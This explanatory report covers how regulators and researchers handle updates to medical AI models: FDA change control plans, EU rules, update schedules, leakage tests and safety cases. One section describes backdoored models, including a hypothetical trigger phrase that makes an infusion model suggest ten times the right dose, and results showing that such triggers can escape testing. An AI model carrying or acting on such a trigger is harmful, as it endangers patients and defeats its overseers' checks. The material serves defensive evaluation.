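According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA's system is based on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged. In 2019, FDA proposed an exception for planned changes to AI devices, and Congress put one into law in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts that a plan for such changes should contain, and the current version, issued in August 2025, keeps them.

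The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also specifies how often updates are expected, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether a person or a program will release it. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, support for new scanners or operating systems, and better performance for a group of patients on whom the maker previously had too little data. The device must keep its original intended use.

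The *modification protocol* describes how the maker will carry out each change, including how it will collect and label data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The maker has to set the pass mark in advance and keep the test data away from the people and programs doing the training. FDA wants the new version compared with both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against harm that builds up over many small updates. If a version fails and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker must record the failure and not release the change.

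The *impact assessment* describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the planned tests address those risks, how one change might affect another, and what all the changes would do together. A safety engineer's impact analysis is similar but usually starts from a particular proposed change, whereas the maker writes the impact assessment before the new weights exist. The maker can consider how retraining might affect results on small children's X-rays, but only the tests in the protocol can show what a particular round of retraining did.

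Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the August guidance, note that a maker has to carry out the changes exactly as planned. If it departs from the plan, it may be selling an illegal device, and FDA can seize the product or ask a court to stop its sale.

### How often to update

More frequent updates deliver improvements sooner, but also give the maker more chances to release a worse version. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) studies how to set the update schedule before any of the future versions exist, and cites FDA's plans as a motivation. The method searches for the most valuable schedule that keeps the expected number of harmful updates within a set limit, where a harmful update is one that lowers average performance.

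In their mathematical model, performance rises at an average rate *μ*, with random variation of size *σ*. If the maker waits a time *h* between updates, the chance that an update makes performance worse is

Φ(−*μ*√*h* ÷ *σ*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. If updating every three months carries a 10% chance of harm each time, the formula gives these results over two years:

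| Time between updates | Number of updates | Chance that each does harm | Expected harmful updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 10% | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 4 | 3.5% | 0.14 |
| 12 months | 2 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

Waiting helps because there are fewer updates and each is more likely to be a real improvement. In tests on simulated data and on records from a large stroke trial, schedules chosen this way did better than updating at regular intervals.

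The model assumes that new patients resemble old ones, so the old version never gets worse while the maker waits. It also leaves out attackers, so a maker would need a separate, faster schedule for security repairs.

### A plan for a chest X-ray model

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. A feeding tube should end in the stomach or intestine, and one that ends in a lung can kill the patient. The software moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. FDA leaves the figures blank, so the ones in this short plan are invented:

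| Part | What the maker writes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model on new X-rays, at most twice a year, to raise the share of misplaced tubes it flags from 85% to at least 90%. Every hospital gets the same version, and an engineer releases it. |
| Protocol: data | Collect X-rays from at least six hospitals. Three radiologists judge the position of each tube. The test X-rays come from other hospitals. |
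| Protocol: retraining | Change only the weights. Keep the same type of input and the same network design. |
| Protocol: testing | Use 400 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 2,000 with correctly placed ones. The model must flag at least 360 of the 400. False alarms may not exceed the original rate by more than 2 percentage points. |
| Protocol: release | Send hospitals the new results and instructions. Review missed tubes every month, and restore the previous version if the model misses more than 15%. |
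| Impact assessment | Benefit: radiologists find more misplaced tubes early. Risks: false alarms delay other urgent X-rays, and the model may get worse for children. Report children's results separately and stop the release if they have fallen. |

Suppose the retrained model flags 368 of the 400 misplaced tubes, or 92%, and passes the other tests. The maker can release it without asking FDA again, but has to document the change and tell hospitals about it.

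Suppose the maker uses the same images to train the model to recognise a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. In FDA's example, the maker needs a new authorisation because the plan didn't mention this function, even though it is as accurate as the old one.

Even a listed change can fall outside the plan. In another of FDA's examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings carries out a planned retraining but has to use a different standard for deciding which answers are right, which also requires a new submission. The same could happen under the X-ray plan if the maker found only two radiologists instead of three.

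A retrained model that still caught only 85% of misplaced tubes would have about a 0.2% chance of reaching the pass mark of 360 by luck. But if the maker trained 20 such models, tested them all on the same 400 X-rays and released the best, the chance of a false pass could be as high as 4%. A careful plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require new X-rays after each failure.

### How many devices have a plan

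Few makers have used this option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and think makers face barriers nobody has yet identified.

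Timing may be part of the explanation, because FDA did not finalise its guidance until December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology AI devices with plans up to April 2026, and FDA cleared 22 of them in 2025. Some makers may also plan no significant changes, and others may be unable to describe their changes precisely enough.

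Most of the changes in the radiology plans concerned retraining on new data, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm, much like the changes in the feeding tube example. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of the device's performance, or how far it would have to drift before the maker retrained the device. Dabek and colleagues found that 72% of the public records for their 43 devices reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The full plans may contain what the public documents omit, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the device usually has only the public documents.

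The maker of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used its plan to update the product. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the rules for the update. The new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The maker also checked whether the new version did any worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

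In principle, a plan can cover a model that learns in use. FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically, and suggests that makers limit how far those changes can go. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn autonomously. In late 2024, an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorised any adaptive AI device, according to MedTech Dive. The Congressional Research Service found no sign, as of June 2026, that FDA had authorised a device based on generative AI. Experience with these plans so far comes mainly from models with one narrow task, so it may be a poor guide to chatbots.

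### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the provider must repeat the assessment after any "substantial modification". The Act counts a change as substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

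The Act adds a rule for systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system or its performance do not count as substantial if the provider planned them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. If the provider of the X-ray model had done this for the twice-yearly retraining, it would not need a new assessment each time. The provider would need one if it offered the model for use on children after having it assessed only for adults. The system still has to meet the Act's requirements after every update.

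The Act does not specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes. One provider might write several pages, like the X-ray plan, while another might write only that the model will adapt to new data and keep its accuracy above 90%. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* treats the FDA's guidance as the most developed example to follow, but European providers are not required to follow it.

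The US and EU also differ in who checks the plan. In the US, the FDA reviews it as part of authorising the device. In the EU, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It can then set the range of future changes and decide whether each update stays within that range, both without outside approval. If EU device law requires an outside assessor for a medical device, that assessor also checks compliance with the AI Act.

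The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them, and it entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
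|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also revise the medical device rules and the list in Annex I, which could change how the Act applies to hospital products.

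### Keeping security updates separate

Exemptions for planned changes are little help with a security flaw that nobody expected. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, classifies changes by their effects, whether or not the maker foresaw them. It also uses the term "substantial modification", which it defines as a change that affects compliance with the Act's security requirements or alters the product's intended purpose. The Act covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, but excludes medical devices that EU device law already covers.

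The Act's introductory notes explain that a security update is not substantial if it is designed to reduce risk and keeps the same intended purpose. The maker may even change how a function works or performs, if the only aim is to reduce the security risk. A new feature can be substantial, even if it comes with a security update, because it may give attackers another way in.

The Act also requires makers to provide security updates separately from feature updates, where technically feasible. An owner can then fix a vulnerability without accepting new features that might disrupt other equipment. Hospitals did not have this choice with version 5.9.2 of the Ivenix pump's software.

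US law requires makers of connected medical devices to have a plan for dealing with new vulnerabilities in a reasonable time, but they may need a new authorisation for a significant change. FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes eases the conflict between these requirements. A maker usually doesn't need a new clearance for a change made solely to strengthen security, if the change has no other impact on the device.

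A programmer working on ordinary software can often meet that condition by correcting a few lines and leaving new features for a later release. The developer of a trained model can make an update solely for security reasons, but can't reliably limit its effects to security. Suppose someone finds that a small sticker on an X-ray plate makes the model overlook a misplaced tube. The developer could fine-tune the approved weights only on images with such stickers and release the result as a security update. But this may also change how the model reads ordinary X-rays, as other fine-tuning can.

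Language models provide some evidence of how large this side effect can be. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) reports that when models were adapted to a subject or taught a new policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed fell within the update's declared scope. An X-ray model with one task might do better, but its maker would have to show that by testing rather than rely on the label "security update".

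A filter that rejects X-rays with an unexpected sticker would come closer to separating the security fix from other changes. If only retraining will fix the flaw, the developer can keep two lines of development. One starts from the approved weights and adds only security training, while the other contains the planned improvements. Hospitals could then install the security version first. This doubles the testing, and the developer eventually has to combine the two versions in another round of training, which could bring the flaw back.

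A maker could also include security retraining in a predetermined change control plan. The plan might permit retraining on newly discovered image manipulations if the inputs and intended use stay the same and the new version resists at least 95% of the attack images while losing no more than 1 percentage point of accuracy on ordinary ones. The plan would not have to name the attack in advance. The maker could collect and label the ordinary test images beforehand, leaving only the attack images to prepare in an emergency. It is uncertain whether FDA would find such a plan specific enough, because it judges plans case by case.

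### Should medical algorithms be locked?

A *locked* algorithm doesn't change by itself after authorisation. In *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether regulators should authorise only the version they have examined or also allow the algorithm to keep learning. They thought much of AI's potential benefit in medicine came from its ability to learn, and they didn't think locking a model would keep it reliable. A hospital's patients change, and so does the relation between what the model measures and what is wrong with them. A model can also give two very similar patients different results, even if nobody updates it.

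They concluded that regulators should focus more on continuous monitoring and risk assessment and less on plans for future changes. This was partly a criticism of FDA's first proposal for such plans, which appeared the same year. FDA now expects makers to monitor devices as they change them, which partly answers that criticism. But if the public summaries of the radiology plans are representative, makers have described their planned changes in much more detail than their monitoring.

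Monitoring detects harm only after patients have been exposed to it, and it needs many cases. Suppose the X-ray model used to miss 15% of misplaced tubes and now misses 20%. The maker would need results for about 340 misplaced tubes to have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A hospital that finds five a month would take more than five years to collect them, while 100 such hospitals could do it together in under a month. Monitoring is therefore a much better substitute for advance testing if hospitals share their results.

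The objection that a plan covers only foreseen changes is partly right. The maker has to foresee what it will do, but not always why. No plan in place in early 2020 could have listed Covid-19, but a plan for retraining on new chest X-rays could still have helped a feeding tube model cope with unusual-looking lungs. That plan would not have allowed the maker to add a Covid detector.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, propose a method that would permit unforeseen updates too. They start with a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an existing task, and calculate a region around the current weights in which every model meets it. In the simplest version, each weight gets a lower and an upper limit. If a weight may vary between 0.8 and 1.2 and training moves it to 1.5, the program sets it back to 1.2. The developer can then train on any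 data and the model will still meet the requirement, with a small, calculable chance of error because the requirement is checked on a limited sample of data. This guarantee holds even if an attacker chose the training data, which would be valuable for a model that learns from its users.

The method doesn't ensure that the model will learn the new task. If the region is too small, it may exclude a necessary security repair. The researchers tested the idea on small image-recognition tasks, hate speech detection and adapting a model to several languages, which are very different from a large chatbot. The guarantee also covers only what the requirement measures, so a requirement for average accuracy wouldn't specifically protect accuracy on children's X-rays.

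## Measuring what a model update changed

A change plan, or a label such as "security update", describes only what a developer means to change. A list of altered weights doesn't show what else changed in the model's behaviour, so the evidence has to come from comparing how the two versions behave or from limiting how far the weights may move.

### Declaring a scope before training

In November 2026 Usama and Qadir proposed that, before training an update, developers commit to a *declared change envelope*, the set of requests on which the update may change the model's decisions. A developer can define the envelope with a rule (requests about patients under 10 kilograms, say), with a description that a fixed second model applies to each request, or with a score and a cut-off. Leakage is the share of decisions outside the envelope that change. An update gets a certificate that its leakage is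 below a chosen limit if it passes a test that has a known, small chance of passing an update above that limit.

Suppose the infusion model handles 1,000 requests, of which 100 concern small children. An update meant only for small children changes 40 of those 100 decisions and 45 of the other 900. Leakage is 45 in 900, or 5%. The total change splits into a part inside the scope and a part outside it:

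total change = (share in scope × change rate inside) + (share outside × leakage)

8.5% = (10% × 40%) + (90% × 5%)

The intended changes alone make up 4% of all decisions, so a useful update like this one can't pass a test that limits total change to 1%. Such tests work well for updates that aren't supposed to change anything. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) starts from the fact that two versions can differ in accuracy only on requests where they disagree. If they disagree on fewer than 1% of requests, we know without checking the right answers that accuracy can't have fallen by more than 1 point. In replayed tests, 56% of harmless updates passed on this basis alone. For the rest, people had to label only the disagreements, which took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for a random sample.

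The developer has to define the scope before training. Otherwise the developer could wait for the results, define the scope as the 85 changed requests and report no leakage. Usama and Qadir prevent this by having the developer publish a hash of the definition, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. A hash doesn't prevent the developer from declaring too broad a scope, and a scope that covers every request can't have any leakage. Usama and Qadir therefore also want every certificate to state what share of traffic the scope covers.

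Measuring leakage doesn't require knowing the right answers, because it only compares two models. The drawback is that an improvement outside the scope counts as leakage too.

### How many requests the test needs

To test an update, the developer runs both versions on a random sample of requests from outside the scope, while users still receive the old version's answers. If leakage were exactly 5%, the chance of seeing no changed decisions in *n* requests would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 59 requests. The same calculation, with a much stricter limit, gave 46,050 tests for the pump's cut-off.

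The figure of 59 is right only if the tester chooses it beforehand and looks at the result once. A tester who runs up to ten tests, each with 59 new requests, and stops at the first pass has about a 39% chance of passing an update that leaks exactly 5%. Checking the results as they come in also makes a wrong pass more likely. Usama and Qadir simulated a tester who recalculated a standard statistical bound after every five requests, with a leakage limit of 2%. This tester passed 33% of the updates whose leakage was at the limit, although the bound was supposed to allow only 5%.

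Their main test asks for stronger evidence. It compares how well a leakage rate of 5% explains the results with how well an average over all possible rates does, counting every rate from 0 to 100% equally (a uniform prior). The tester rules out 5% once the average explains the results at least 20 times better. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that this ratio *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks. When none of *t* decisions has changed, the average works out at 1 ÷ (*t* + 1), so the condition is

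1 ÷ (*t* + 1) ≥ 20 × 0.95<sup>*t*</sup>

This first holds at 158 requests.

The extra 99 requests allow the tester to look at any time and to carry on after bad luck. A single changed decision fails the 59-request test, but here it only raises the number needed from 158 to 210. The tester can also continue to a stricter limit without having planned to. A tester who is willing to fix the limit in advance can use a cheaper sequential test:

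| Test, with no changed decisions | Requests for a 5% limit | Requests for a 2% limit | When the tester may look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fixed-size test | 59 | 149 | Once |
| Sequential test for one limit | About 70 | 172 | At any time |
| Sequential test with a uniform prior | 158 | 451 | At any time, for any limit |

A little leakage increases the number of requests a test needs far more than being free to check the results as they come in. In simulation, with a 2% limit and true leakage of 1%, the uniform-prior test needed a median of 2,340 requests and the one-limit test needed 1,070.

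All these numbers are valid only if the requests are a random sample of the traffic the model will serve and nobody used them to train or choose the update.

### What real updates changed

Usama and Qadir tested their idea on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated parts of the study on four other models with up to 72 billion weights. In one update they trained a model on medical exam questions, in another on legal ones, and in a third on a new office policy of filing science and technology news under Business. For most updates they used LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, but they also tried retraining all the weights, preference training and reinforcement learning.

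| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the scope | Leakage | Share of all changes inside the scope | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news policy | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news policy | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | 2.7% |

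Runs like these gave the 7–36% range in the previous section, and none of the ordinary LoRA updates could meet a 5% limit.

Some of the change is numerical noise. Computers round slightly differently depending on which requests they process together, which can change a decision that was nearly a tie. Rerunning the *unchanged* Qwen model with the requests grouped differently altered 0.7% of its decisions. Such a test therefore can't show that leakage is much below 1%, but noise is far too small to explain leakage of 10% or 20%.

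An accuracy test would have missed most of the damage from the medical update. Outside medicine, Qwen's accuracy rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7% of its decisions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

The news policy shows how a model can learn a rule its developer didn't intend. In the training questions, Business was always option C and science and technology always option D. The model learned to classify the news correctly, but it also learned to favor the letter C, and more than 80% of its changed answers on other subjects moved to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%. The result was worse after training Qwen to accept 400 false statements, each of which contradicted what the model believed. It learned to avoid its own preferred answer everywhere, changed about 98% of decisions outside the update's scope, and scored well below chance.

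An update's description was almost useless for predicting where the update would leak, that is, change decisions outside its scope. A model's answers about whether a question fell within the scope predicted these changes about as well as a coin toss. The old model's confidence was a much better guide for the medical and legal updates. Those updates changed more than half of the decisions that had been near-ties, but fewer than 1 in 200 of those the old model had been surest of. A trial run with a quarter of the training was usually the best guide. Even with such a forecast, a developer would have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic as in scope to keep leakage to 5%. Engineers analyze the impact of a code change before making it, but developers have no good equivalent for model updates unless they train something first.

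### Anchoring an update to old decisions

*Anchoring* worked better than training for less time, shrinking the update or mixing in old examples, each of which left too much leakage or removed much of the intended change. While the model trains on the new material, it also receives ordinary requests without answers, and the training penalises it for departing from the old model's probabilities on those requests. The developer needs only a copy of the old model and a collection of past requests.

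With anchoring, all six combinations in the table could be certified at 5% in at least one setting, after 200 to 1,750 requests. All six passed again when Usama and Qadir retrained them and tested them on questions held back until the end. The news policy remained almost intact, but Qwen's small medical gain fell from 2.8 points to around 2. Anchoring also has to use requests in the same format as the real ones, since anchoring on general chat text barely helped with multiple-choice questions. On a Mistral model, no version passed reliably.

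Leakage can add up over several updates. After four ordinary updates in a row, 41% of Llama's original decisions outside all four scopes had changed, compared with 5.8% after four anchored updates. In the worst case the leaks never overlap, so certificates of 5% each guarantee nothing after 20 updates. At Cursor's pace of a release every five hours, 20 updates take about four days. A developer who updates that often would need to compare each version directly with a fixed baseline, or use a much stricter limit than the noise allows.

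The method can certify whether a chatbot picks the right answers on a multiple-choice exam, but it cannot yet certify open-ended chat. Usama and Qadir gave the models 2,000 chat prompts and had another model judge whether each new answer had the same substance as the old one. Regrouping the requests, with no change to the model, changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's answers and 11% of Llama's, because one different word early in a long answer can change the rest. The anchored medical update changed 24% of Qwen's answers, only slightly more than regrouping did, while the ordinary one changed 42%. Anchoring therefore probably helped, but no model, not even the unchanged one, could pass at a limit of 5% or even 10%. The researchers also did not check how often the judging model was wrong.

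### Harm to a particular group

An average can also hide serious changes. One anchored update had only 5.3% leakage overall on Qwen, but it changed about 90% of the answers to questions about people and places related to the edited facts. If small children are 1% of a hospital's patients, an update could change every decision about them and add only 1 percentage point to leakage. The hospital should ask for a separate certificate for small children, and for a test of whether any changes make decisions worse.

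Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, study such a test. Each group of requests gets its own limit on how much performance may fall, and the developer keeps the old model unless the new one passes for every group. They warn against confusing a rule that allows an update unless tests show a drop beyond the limit with one that allows it only if tests show that any drop is within the limit. Under the first rule, imprecise tests make a harmful update more likely to pass. If performance has fallen by 20 points, the limit is 5, and the measurement has a standard error of 10, the first rule would allow the update about 56% of the time and the second less than 0.1%.

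Testing more groups can make it even easier for a harmful update to pass, because testers usually require stronger evidence of harm in each group to avoid false alarms. In one simulation, there were 32 groups with 512 examples each, and one group was slightly beyond its limit. A rule that blocked release only when harm was detected still released the model in 99.7% of trials. Requiring evidence that every group was within its limit reduced this to 2.6%.

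The stricter rule needs a lot of data. With the simplest form of the test, showing that accuracy in a group has fallen by no more than 5 points takes about 2,400 labelled examples, even if the two models score the same. When Zhang and colleagues tried the procedure on real images of handwritten digits, it kept the old model every time for lack of evidence. Keeping the old model is a cautious default if it is merely less accurate. But if the update closes a security hole that attackers are using, lack of evidence is a poor reason to keep the old model, because doing so leaves the hole open.

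### A certified region of weights

A leakage test begins once the new version exists. In December 2025, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues proposed a method that instead sets limits in advance on how far each weight may move. They certify the model's average accuracy on its earlier task.

Passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers accounts for every permitted weight at once. Suppose an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight that may lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The result lies between 1.6 and 2.4. If the next weight may lie between 0.5 and 1, the next result lies between 0.8 and 2.4. When the lowest possible score for the right answer is higher than the highest possible score for any other, every model with permitted weights gets that example right. The share of such examples in a test set is therefore a guaranteed minimum accuracy on that set for any permitted update.

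The developer then adds a margin to the target accuracy because the test sample is limited. With 10,000 test examples and a 1% chance of error, the margin is about 1.5 points, so guaranteeing 90% accuracy requires about 91.5% on the sample.

The ranges widen quickly as they pass through more layers, because the calculation assumes that all the worst cases happen together, even when no single set of weights could produce them all. In a deep network, the early layers may end up practically frozen. This limits the scale of the method. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified a whole network for handwritten digits, but it had only three layers. For photographs, they certified only the final part of a larger pre-trained network. For hate speech and for reviews in several languages, they left the language models unchanged and certified a single layer that classified the models' output. Nobody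 has yet used the method to certify an update to a chatbot's main weights.

Each new task adds a region, and the weights must stay where all the regions overlap, so the model has less and less room to learn. Keeping some old examples helps because the developer can then calculate a new region around the current weights. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so an update could also move the errors to different patients. A leakage test would be more likely to catch this.

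### A budget for harmful updates

Even a good test sometimes passes a bad update, so a developer who plans many updates may want to limit the total risk. The scheduling method of Zhou and colleagues, from October 2026, sets a limit on the expected number of harmful updates, and each planned update uses up part of that limit.

Take an infusion model that its developer retrains every three months. Each retraining improves it by 1 point on average, but a version three months newer has a 10% chance of being worse than the one in use. With the formula from the previous section, that chance is 3.5% for a version six months newer. Some possible schedules for one year are:

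| Updates at the start of | Expected harmful updates | Average gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters 2, 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 1.5 points |
| Quarters 2 and 4 | 0.135 | 1.25 points |
| Quarter 3 only | 0.035 | 1 point |
| Quarter 2 only | 0.10 | 0.75 points |

With a budget of 0.05 expected harmful updates, the developer should update once, in quarter 3. Updating once in quarter 2 would be riskier and gain less. Expected numbers add up whether or not the updates are independent, so the budget also keeps the chance of any harmful update at or below 5%.

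With dozens of possible dates, there are too many schedules to list. Zhou and colleagues use records of past training to estimate the gain and risk of every possible switch, then apply dynamic programming, which builds the best long schedule out of the best shorter ones. The resulting schedule uses the budget unevenly, updating more often when the model is improving quickly and steadily. In their simulations with the clearest improvement, it achieved 82% of the gain from updating at every opportunity with a budget of 0.01, compared with 53% for the best regular interval. Their mathematics also suggests that being more cautious loses fairly little over long periods, because making the budget ten times smaller adds a roughly fixed amount to each wait.

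The budget counts all harmful updates equally, however harmful they are. A version that is slightly worse at rounding uses as much of the budget as one that doubles a dose. The budget also depends on estimates from past training, which may be wrong. Because the schedule is fixed in advance, it doesn't use what the developer learns by testing each version. A developer could, however, use the schedule to decide when to offer an update and a leakage test to decide whether to release it.

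### Keeping the released file recoverable

Evaluation reports and approvals refer to one exact model file, and ordinary fine-tuning replaces that file with another. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to change the weights a model uses while keeping the released file recoverable bit for bit.

Developers often shrink a model for release by rounding every weight to one of 16 levels. If neighbouring levels are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, any weight between 0.45 and 0.55, an interval called its *cell*, becomes 0.5. In-cell learning trains the weight to move only within its cell, perhaps to 0.53. The server uses 0.53, but rounding it again gives 0.5, exactly as in the released file. The changes are stored in a separate, much smaller file that is added to the released weights, so staff can undo them by leaving that file out.

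Despite this small amount of room, Liu and colleagues wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into published versions of Qwen and Gemma models. They then wrote six sets of facts, one after another, into a model with 8 billion weights. After each set, rounding returned the expected levels for all 6.9 billion weights that the method may change. In two other long sequences, a single weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell, so it makes sense to run the check every time.

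Each update uses up some of the room available for later ones. In sequences of updates on a smaller model, each update after the first left roughly 80% of the room that remained before it, which limits the total the model can learn this way to about two or three times what it learned from the first update. The developer can make more room by rounding the current weights into a new released file, but that creates a new baseline. In the six-part sequence, which included this rounding, the model kept at least 92.8% of what it had learned from each earlier set, but by the end it learned new sets only about half as well as at the start.

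A recoverable file is an excellent basis for rollback, but it isn't evidence about the model that people are using. In one sequence of updates, the first update alone lowered the model's score on a common-sense test by 8.2 points, even though the released file could still be recovered bit for bit. Liu and colleagues write that they do "*not* claim that the release's validation transfers to the updated model". A hospital would have to list both the released file and the update file in its inventory, check both signatures, and evaluate the combination.

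### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Suppose an update makes the infusion model suggest ten times the right dose whenever a patient's notes contain a nonsense phrase that appears in no real note. The developer runs 158 ordinary requests, finds that no decision changed and issues a valid certificate. An attacker who knows the phrase can still cause an overdose every time by adding it to a patient's notes.

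Suppose leakage, the share of all decisions that were outside the update's scope but changed anyway, was at most 1% in a test. If the traffic later shifts, but no kind of request becomes more than three times as common as it was in the test, leakage can't exceed 3%. But an attacker can put a phrase that never appeared in the test into every request. No finite multiple bounds that increase, so the 3% limit doesn't apply.

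More testing of the same kind won't necessarily find such a phrase. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who trains a model can plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, that no efficient tester can detect by sending requests and reading the answers. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) showed how to build backdoors into a large class of networks so that even someone who can read all the weights can't detect them. Both results are mathematical constructions that assume a dishonest trainer, and an outsider who can only add bad examples to the training data may leave more traces. But they mean that no general test can clear an update from an untrusted developer.

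Each of the four methods leaves an attacker something to use:

| Method | What it limits | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Declared change envelope | Changed decisions on ordinary requests outside the scope | Use a rare trigger, or hide harm inside the scope |
| Certified region | Loss of average accuracy, whatever the training data | Find an input that some permitted model gets wrong |
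| Budget for harmful updates | Expected number of updates that lower average performance | Plant a backdoor that leaves the average alone |
| In-cell learning | Departure from the recoverable file | Put a backdoor in the separate file |

The certified region gives the most protection against poisoned training data, because its guarantee doesn't depend on where the data came from. A hospital could also check for itself that every weight in a new version lies within the published limits. In principle, the developer could choose a tougher requirement than average accuracy, such as accuracy on a set of known attacks. Every permitted update would then meet that requirement, but the guarantee would cover only attacks like those in the set.

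The budget offers much less. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the poisoned update barely lowered the model's general knowledge score, and a slight improvement elsewhere would have made the update count as harmless.

In-cell learning helps staff recover after someone discovers a backdoor, because they can return to the exact released file without searching for a clean copy. This doesn't help if the backdoor was already in the release. In-cell learning also does nothing to keep a backdoor out, since cells with room for thousands of facts probably have room for a trigger phrase.

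A developer can test all known attacks instead of a sample. If the security team has saved 500, the developer can run all 500 on both versions of the model and look at every answer that changed. To find new attacks, people or programs have to search for them, and they have to search again with each version because an update can create new vulnerabilities.

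## Keeping a safety argument valid across versions

Leakage tests and searches for new attacks produce evidence about one version of a model. The safety case for a hospital's infusion model also rests on older evidence, such as tests of the pump, checks of the training data and trials with nurses. After every update, somebody has to decide how much of that older evidence still applies to the new version.

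Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. They support the method but admit that there is little solid evidence of how well it works. Without the right attitude, a safety case can become a paper exercise, a danger that a review highlighted after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. This could easily happen to a safety case that describes last year's version of a model.

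### Linking claims to versions

To maintain a safety case, engineers record which evidence supports each claim and which versions of the system each item of evidence depends on. When one of those versions changes, software marks the evidence, and every claim that depends on it, for review.

Some claims concern the outside world, so they can fail even when no version number has changed. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses *safety performance indicators* to monitor these claims. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that an indicator compares a measurement with a threshold, and the claim holds only while the measurement stays on the right side of it. *Build, monitor, and measure your live safety case in nLoop* describes a tool that connects such indicators to a safety case and updates the status of its claims as new evidence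 arrives. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes turning every item of evidence into a metric or a logical formula, which would let software do more of the checking.

Here is a small safety case for the infusion model, with invented figures. The hospital is using version 7 of the weights when it opens a ward for premature babies.

| Claim | Evidence | Depends on | After the update |
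|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of suggested rates for adults are seriously wrong | 12 errors in 2,000 test cases | Weights 7 | Test again |
| The pump's cut-off fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 46,050 failure-free tests | Pump software 3 | Keep |
| The training examples have the right answers | Pharmacists checked a sample | Training data 4 | Keep for old examples, check new ones |
| Nurses notice seriously wrong suggestions | Trial with 40 nurses | Weights 7, screen design 2 | Decide whether to repeat |
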